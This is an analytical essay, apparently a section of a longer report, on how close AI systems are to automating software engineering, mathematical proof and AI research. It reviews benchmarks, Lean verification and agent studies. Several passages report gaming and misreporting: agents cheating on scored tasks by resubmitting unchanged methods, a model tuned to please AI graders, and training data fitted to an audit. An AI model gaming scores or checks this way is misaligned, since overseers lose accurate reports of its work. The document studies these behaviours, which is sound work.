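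In November METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. That is faster than many people close to the work expected. Early in 2026 a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that her month-old forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

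*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

### What a passing test leaves out

SWE-bench, long the standard test of coding agents, gives a model real problems from open-source projects and runs tests to check its repairs. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, rejected half of the changes that passed the tests, because the quality was poor or because the changes broke the project's conventions. If that proportion held generally, a model that scored 80% would produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time.

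METR found the same effect in its follow-up work, where agents scored substantially lower when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. This weakness in automatic scoring affects training as well as measurement, because the same kind of test often supplies the reward.

High scores also leave little room to compare models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that gives a clearer ranking by putting many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best model in one field isn't necessarily the best in the other,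 even though programs can check the answers in both.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are so unlike real work that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He draws on differences that METR listed: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few impose tight limits on resources, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the times for humans to complete the tasks come from a small and biased sample. These are good reasons to doubt that a 16-hour horizon means two days of an engineer's ordinary work, but weaker reasons to dismiss the trend, because success on real tasks has also risen.

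### Agents at work

Early evidence from real work was discouraging. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, AI tools from early that year slowed experienced developers by 19%. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* compares this result with the rising benchmark trend. The two measure different things, since a model can complete an isolated task for someone new to the code and still slow down a developer who knows it well. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the models it tested had time horizons of an hour or two at most.

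The most detailed recent figures come from OpenAI, which estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. The last figure is the most relevant to an AI software engineer because it concerns building a large working system.

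Researchers have nevertheless come to depend on the agents. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and the top 10% each used at least $23,000. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents' combined running time per researcher rose from about 4 hours a day to about 46, and that more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

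Such answers are good evidence that the tools are valuable to people who use them every day, but they don't measure how much more the team produces. The success rates are also flawed, as OpenAI acknowledges, because researchers may have changed the tasks they assigned as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers moved on to harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the agents' weak points.

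Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Based on the models' general capability scores, he expects them to handle benchmark tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from differences in how human time is measured. METR's human testers had never seen the code, and an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast. If that explained a factor of ten, a threefold gap would remain at OpenAI. The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are also extrapolated, because METR had not measured the horizons of the models concerned.

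The disagreement is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks that take around three hours, while the horizon in METR's tests is now about a working week, roughly 13 times as long. A tenfold difference in familiarity with the code would explain most of that gap. On this rough calculation, the benchmarks are more misleading about an agent's reliability than about whether it can sometimes do a long piece of work.

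### Whether longer horizons became days of work

In 2025 some sceptics accepted that a model might soon pass METR's eight-hour tests, but predicted that it would not reliably produce a day's worth of an engineer's output, even with access to everything on the engineer's computer. They also expected real performance to fall further behind benchmark results over time.

The first part of the prediction has held so far. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed to complete about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though they included the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

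The prediction of a widening gap is harder to assess. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implied, which supports the sceptics. But success on the longest tasks that OpenAI reports nearly tripled over the seven months from March. Both can be true if agents are getting better at difficult work but still fail at some short tasks, perhaps because the request was unclear or a tool broke. Sceptics who expected little real progress on day-long tasks were wrong, but a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can reliably complete a day's work.

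An agent that succeeds a third of the time can still save work if instructing it and checking its results take little time. Suppose an engineer needs one hour to write a task's instructions and check the result, and six hours to do the task herself. If the agent has a 35% chance of success, she spends one hour on the attempt and has a 65% chance of having to do the six hours of work anyway, for an expected total of 4.9 hours. If instructions and checking took three hours, the expected total would be 6.9 hours, longer than doing the task without the agent.

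### What is still missing

METR's payment task came with 3,000 words of instructions. In a company, working out those instructions is often a large part of the engineer's job, and they may change once users try the first version. Recent progress has not reliably included this skill. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's assessment, based partly on other users' reactions, but it is what one would expect from training that rewards models for passing checks.

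Somebody also has to review the agents' work. With agents running for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, a researcher who did nothing but review could spend only about 1 hour 24 minutes on each eight-hour day of agent work. OpenAI's staff still consider themselves better than the agents at judging code quality, so they can't just hand the review to another agent. The share of a company's code written by AI doesn't measure this review, or the human work of choosing the task and rejecting earlier attempts.

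Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, considers reliability the central problem of generative AI and calls 50% success a low bar. Failures on short tasks don't make long tasks hopeless, because an agent can correct its errors. If an agent succeeded on 80% of 16-minute steps and could never correct an error, it would complete a six-hour task less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's agents succeed on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, so they must be noticing and repairing many of their own mistakes. Still, a payment system that worked 35% of the time, or even 95%, would be useless, and an employer needs to know which of an agent's results it can trust. Even a perfectly reliable agent would speed up only the coding part of AI research.

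The least studied part of the job is maintaining a large system for years. An engineer who has done this remembers why a strange line of code is there, which customer depends on it, and what happened the last time someone removed it. METR gives neither its human testers nor its AI agents this kind of history, so that the comparison is fair. Even if a model completed every METR task, the results would not show whether its code would still be workable after a year of changes.

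## The AI mathematician

Mathematics avoids two difficulties of software engineering. A correct proof stays correct, so nobody has to maintain it, and unlike customers' complaints about software, most famous problems are stated exactly.

Developers can check a model's mathematics in two ways. If a problem has a single numerical answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. The comparison takes almost no computation, but someone has to know the correct answer beforehand, and a model can reach that answer by faulty reasoning. Developers can check proofs with a proof assistant, usually Lean.

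### How Lean checks a proof

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A user writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof against a few logical axioms.

For any whole number n, there is a larger prime. The usual proof of this theorem is to multiply all the numbers from 1 to n, add 1, and pick a prime p that divides the result. If p were no larger than n, it would also divide the product, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible. A lecturer might leave out half of these steps, but Lean code has to include every step or cite a theorem from Mathlib, a shared library of formalised mathematics.

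Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalising proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Models now do much of this work. After OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, GPT-6 Astra formalised it in 17 hours.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. This became pressing on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read.

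The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked the proof in a day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so a bug in any one of them is unlikely to matter. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Few human proofs of this length are checked this thoroughly.

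### Problems with known answers

Competition problems are the easiest to use as a test, because their authors know that a fairly short solution exists. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of much harder, research-level problems whose answers a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since the first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, but the corrections could explain only a small part of the rise.

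A correct numerical answer doesn't show that a model can write a proof. In the First Proof test, models must prove results from the research of the mathematicians who set it. One of them, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, told Scientific American that they looked for problems requiring some originality, not just a combination of standard techniques. In the second batch, in June 2026, the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

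### Open problems

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about an open problem he had posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed positive δ. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014, and nine researchers signed a companion paper explaining the proof.

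The ten results that OpenAI announced in August came with Lean certificates, which verify the proofs but can't detect missing citations. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had first claimed that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

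In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The question is whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a shrinking vortex that does so under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem together and reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started.

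In October, OpenAI followed this with 722 manuscripts, divided into 372 groups of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Producing the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

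OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI also revised 14 papers, and a company representative said that about half the results were released without full verification. Hardly anyone could have read the papers within a day, so three withdrawals out of 722 don't show that the error rate is low.

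| Result | Announced in 2026 | Outside checks | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (disproof) | May | Nine mathematicians studied the proof | Nothing major |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | September | A Cambridge-led team thinks the Lean proof is probably valid | A paper that matches the Lean code |
| OpenAI's 372 groups of results | October | Varies; many have Lean proofs | Independent review of most papers |
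| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | October | Five physicists matched the Lean code to the problem | The written proof, which OpenAI has kept private |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Lean and Mathlib communities; Sutherland | An explanation people can follow |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | November | None reported | A numerical certificate that the proof needs |

A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants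 to use the method could spend months studying the wrong argument.

### How much of the work people did

Success on open problems seems to depend heavily on how much computing a company will pay for. On FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems, models solved only two within the fixed budget but more with a larger one. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the work on Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars, over a thousand times the cost of the ten August results.

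The Navier–Stokes result also depended on people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had learned to stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that together they reach infinite speed. Their method needed an irregular outside force, and the AI's contribution was to make that force smooth. OpenAI's staff directed the search by giving different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moving agents to Navier–Stokes after a simpler case was solved, and passing the best ideas between groups.

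The proof that Yang–Mills theory exists followed a similar course. The theory underlies much of particle physics, and proving that it exists is a step towards solving another of the Clay problems. OpenAI's model built on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, the "mass gap", and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

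Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler problem he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he admits he has not yet mastered. Claude did more than fill in details for an expert, but Alpöge still chose the direction, a skill that research mathematicians spend years learning.

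A human mathematician may also have proved the same theorem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier, and that mathematicians are still working through it.

Finding a proof is only part of a mathematician's job. *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?*, a prediction market run by the mathematician Daniel Litt, also counts creating definitions and making conjectures. There is much less evidence that AI can do these. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between old ones. Claude's proof may contain either, but it is too long and untidy for anyone to know. Alpöge says the code "is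 full of garbage" and expects most of the argument will turn out to be unnecessary.

Current systems are not yet AI mathematicians under the definition of narrow AGI used here. They can prove some theorems that no one had been able to prove, which is beyond expert level, but people still choose most of the problems and often the approach. The 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed are the best evidence that models can work without a specialist's guidance, but this evidence is incomplete because OpenAI did not publish its prompts.

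### Forecasts and what happened

Most forecasters underestimated how fast models would solve famous problems. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that another Clay problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

The February 2025 scenario *A history of the future* was bolder and more accurate. It had Google DeepMind solving a Clay problem in 2025 or 2026, almost entirely by AI and with a huge amount of computing power. It named the wrong company but got the rest nearly right. However, a forecast that depends on the Clay Institute's verdict would still be unresolved, because the institute listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November and considers a prize only after publication, a wait of at least two years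 and general acceptance.

Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, makes the most detailed case for a superhuman AI mathematician. His *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025) describes a system that would take a problem and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, if a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. He considered such a system a serious possibility within four to eight years, or roughly 2029 to 2033, even if AI did not speed up its own development.

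Hilton's argument starts from games such as chess and Go, where a program could easily score performance and researchers reached superhuman play with relatively little effort. Mathematics can be scored in a similar way, and models had gone from struggling with primary-school arithmetic to Olympiad gold in four years. But human-written problems would eventually stop being enough, because a model can't learn to surpass people from a fixed set of problems that people have solved. Hilton thought two more abilities would be enough, given sufficient scale. A model would have to generate a wide range of new problems of gradually increasing difficulty, and translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal code reliably enough that it couldn't cheat the checker.

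One commenter replying to Hilton disputes the need to translate proofs into formal language. Human mathematicians mostly check each other's proofs informally, so a model might learn to do the same, and the commenter suspects that companies reached Olympiad gold this way. Hilton accepts that informal checking could work in principle but expects formal checking to be more robust. Translation has since become cheap much sooner than most people expected, which supports him on one point.

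Hilton's milestone itself is harder to judge. Some of the problems solved this year had been open for far longer than ten years, but his definition requires a system to succeed reliably. A list of successes doesn't measure reliability, and neither does the number of failures, since some of the problems OpenAI posed may be too hard for anyone to solve. First Proof is a better test because people have already solved its problems. A system that met Hilton's definition should solve all ten, and in June the best system solved six or seven. That score is probably out of date, because OpenAI began training its stronger internal model only in late August. Hilton now thinks that, if anything, he underestimated the pace.

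Prediction markets were more cautious. *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* is a market on whether AI will be able to solve any written problem that a team of Fields medallists, winners of the subject's highest honour, could solve. The probability was 19% in October 2025, before any of the results in the table.

### What a mathematician could do for AI research

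Hilton deliberately left self-improvement out of his forecast. He expected his system to transform mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics, but to help most experimental sciences less, because a shortage of theorems doesn't hold them back. AI research is largely experimental, so his reasoning suggests the system would help it less too.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, shows what mathematical search can do for AI development. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method. Google DeepMind also reported several practical gains:

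- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- A faster way of dividing up large matrix multiplications sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23% and cut total training time by 1%.
- A simpler arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary bits from the design of a future Google AI chip.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the second gain is a real, if tiny, case of AI helping to build its successor. A 23% speed-up that cut total training time by only 1% implies that the component took up about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth a little over three days of ordinary progress, and a laboratory would need about 109 such savings a year to match the usual pace.

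AlphaEvolve made these gains by testing programs, not by proving theorems. It could test each candidate in minutes or hours, whereas a new training method may need an expensive run to show whether it works. AlphaEvolve is therefore better evidence that AI can automate engineering than that a superhuman mathematician would be valuable.

According to another reply to Hilton, a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. The argument is based on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a precise link between proofs and programs. For example, a constructive proof that every list has a sorted version contains a program that sorts lists. The argument is right for programs with a complete formal specification, but engineers rarely have one.

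Lovre, in *Prediction on mathematics and AI*, expects superhuman pure mathematicians to come first and machine-learning scientists soon afterwards, because he thinks mathematical ability will generalise far. Work on mathematical AI could also advance AI less directly, even if the theorems themselves matter little. Hilton notes that it tends to produce general discoveries about machine learning, which companies can then use elsewhere.

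Theorems that explained why deep learning works could help AI research far more than an improvement to any single component. Researchers can't yet reliably predict from theory whether a change to a training method will help, so they try it. A good theory might let a laboratory rule out half of its experiments in advance and test twice as many promising ideas on the same hardware.

So far, mathematical results about computing provide little evidence on whether an AI mathematician would enable recursive self-improvement. Ryu's result on Nesterov's method applies to convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms, but the functions minimised in training neural networks are far more irregular. In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly any algorithm can solve the hardest cases of a logical problem. If the disproof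 holds, it is a major result in computer science, but it doesn't show how to train a better model.

A theory of deep learning would first need definitions that capture what matters in real networks. Current systems have shown the least ability at writing such definitions, and Lean can't supply the missing training signal. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but only experiments can show whether the definitions describe the networks that laboratories train.

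## The AI researcher

An AI researcher would have to decide which of these experiments are worth running and then run them. Suppose a human researcher wonders whether a language model learns more from a set of mathematics problems if it sees the easy ones first. Her project has six steps, and AI systems are much better at some than others.

| Step | In this example | How far AI can do it in late 2026 |
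|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Does the order of the problems matter? | People still choose nearly all the questions |
| Design an experiment | Train one small model on easy problems first and another in random order | Well if there is a score to improve, poorly otherwise |
| Write the code | Sort the problems and change the training program | Almost entirely |
| Run it | Start both training runs and restart them if a machine fails | Almost entirely, at least in small projects |
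| Read the result | Judge whether a two-point difference is real | Agents notice flaws but misjudge which ones matter |
| Decide what to do next | Repeat the test at a larger scale, change it or give up | Improving, but people make the important decisions |

The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected roughly this pattern, with engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

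### Experiments with a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests of AI research skill and finds that most give the agent a number to improve. RE-Bench, for example, has seven machine-learning engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under time limits. An agent can approach such a task by hill climbing, which means making a change, measuring the result, and keeping the change if the number goes up.

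Agents have become very good at speeding up AI training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

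Anthropic's test is a fair measure of progress between models, since the task stayed the same. It doesn't show that Claude is 13 times as good as a person, because a person given a month would presumably get well past a 4-fold speedup. Claude also couldn't speed up a company's main training runs 52-fold, since engineers have already removed most of the waste from that code. AlphaEvolve's work on such code cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

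Karpathy's "autoresearch" uses hill climbing to improve how a model is trained. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model briefly, checks a fixed measure of how well or how efficiently it learned, and tries again. Kirgis and colleagues also describe a large-scale search by the company Prime Intellect, in which agents beat the company's human baseline for quickly training a model of GPT-2's level. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system selects among the new versions by their scores on programming tests. It is the closest existing system to Yudkowsky's seed AI, although parts of its search procedure stay fixed.

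Repeating other people's research has also become easy for AI. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published study's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Finding out why an experiment went wrong can be harder. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

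### Agents that choose their own methods

Making code faster takes little scientific imagination. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its agents a more open-ended problem, finding out how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents designed all of its own experiments and closed 97% of the gap.

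The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, and used roughly $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The methods that worked in the test did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, caving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the other agents' results and a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and described the method in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. The agent then trained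 the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and received a score.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

fraction closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. They then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

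For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the hardware for its experiments, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

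The comparison favours the agents in two ways, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. First, the people could not test and revise their ideas. This matters a great deal because one weak benchmark reduces an idea's score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, though a single round of revision might have fixed some of those ideas. Second, the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average.

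Luck can't explain the whole improvement, however, because the agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained using the human ideas, so they show that the agents' methods work but not whether people who could run experiments would have found better ones.

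Chen and colleagues also tested whether human guidance helps. Agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the results were similar. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But people had already chosen which failures to reduce and worked out how to measure them, so the guidance covered only the method for reducing them. The agents with no human idea had also read the literature, and they mostly refined what they found there. When the failure was caving in to users, 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique. The test is good evidence that AI can design experiments within an established line of work, but hardly any evidence about whether it can start a new one.

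Another test came closer to self-improvement because a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The test covered only those ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had used the audit to choose among its attempts, so it may have partly fitted its data to the audit.

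Agents that work towards a score can also try to cheat. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better result by chance.

### Questions without a score

Some developers have tested AI's ability to do open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. The Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a 2025 workshop at a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know which papers were AI-written. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as agreed. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at the main conference of a leading language-research society, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

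Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence. When the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each of 20 poor papers had a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one got in would be 88%. Sakana disclosed how many papers it had entered, but one acceptance out of three at a workshop is still very little evidence.

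Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main question from an unpublished paper, gave it to an agent, and asked one of the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the grader had spent months on the problem. They used two papers, one on how far researchers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other on detecting when new data differ from the data used to train a model for tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing for experiments.

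The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault they could not fix was in their own scaffold. This surprised the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since 9 of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

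The graders found the agents' opening ideas similar to their own first approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were negative. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so dropping ideas this quickly left them with the least interesting ones. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

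A failed experiment may mean that the idea is wrong or that the test was too weak to detect an effect. If a small experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, a researcher who tries three good ideas once each will wrongly discard all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). An experienced scientist would suspect the test and put more resources into it. One agent tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this "highly non-scientific".

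Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to change the experiments. The AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

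If AI reviewers can recognise good research better than agents can produce it, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as a training signal. But this study can't show that reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have judged them correctly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now out of date. GPT-6 Astra might do better, although more skill at solving exact problems would not necessarily help an agent recognise a weak experiment.

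Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the successful agents of Chen and colleagues and the unsuccessful ones of Kirgis and colleagues. The studies differ in several ways, including the standard of success, since it is easier to beat an untested idea than to satisfy a reviewer for a top conference. The most important difference is probably the feedback. An agent that learns within an hour whether its idea worked can succeed despite poor judgment by trying 150 ideas, whereas one whose only feedback is a critical review has to work out for itself what to change.

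### Choosing the next experiment

A few studies have tried to measure research judgment directly. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026 when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

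Anthropic warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it picked moments at which the person could have done better. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and 10 are poor. A model that improved on 64% of the poor ones would fix about six. If it also replaced a tenth of the 90 good decisions with worse ones, it would spoil nine, and the research would suffer overall. The sample is also small, so chance alone could move the 64% by about eight points either way. The rise between models is more informative than either figure, but it depends on Claude's judgment of other Claude models.

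Models can also try to predict whether an idea will work before anyone tests it. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems do this more accurately than human experts in some situations. A laboratory could use a reliable forecaster to skip the experiments most likely to fail, even if the forecaster produced no ideas itself. But people or other systems would have to supply the ideas, and the agents in the shadow evaluation abandoned reasonable ideas too soon.

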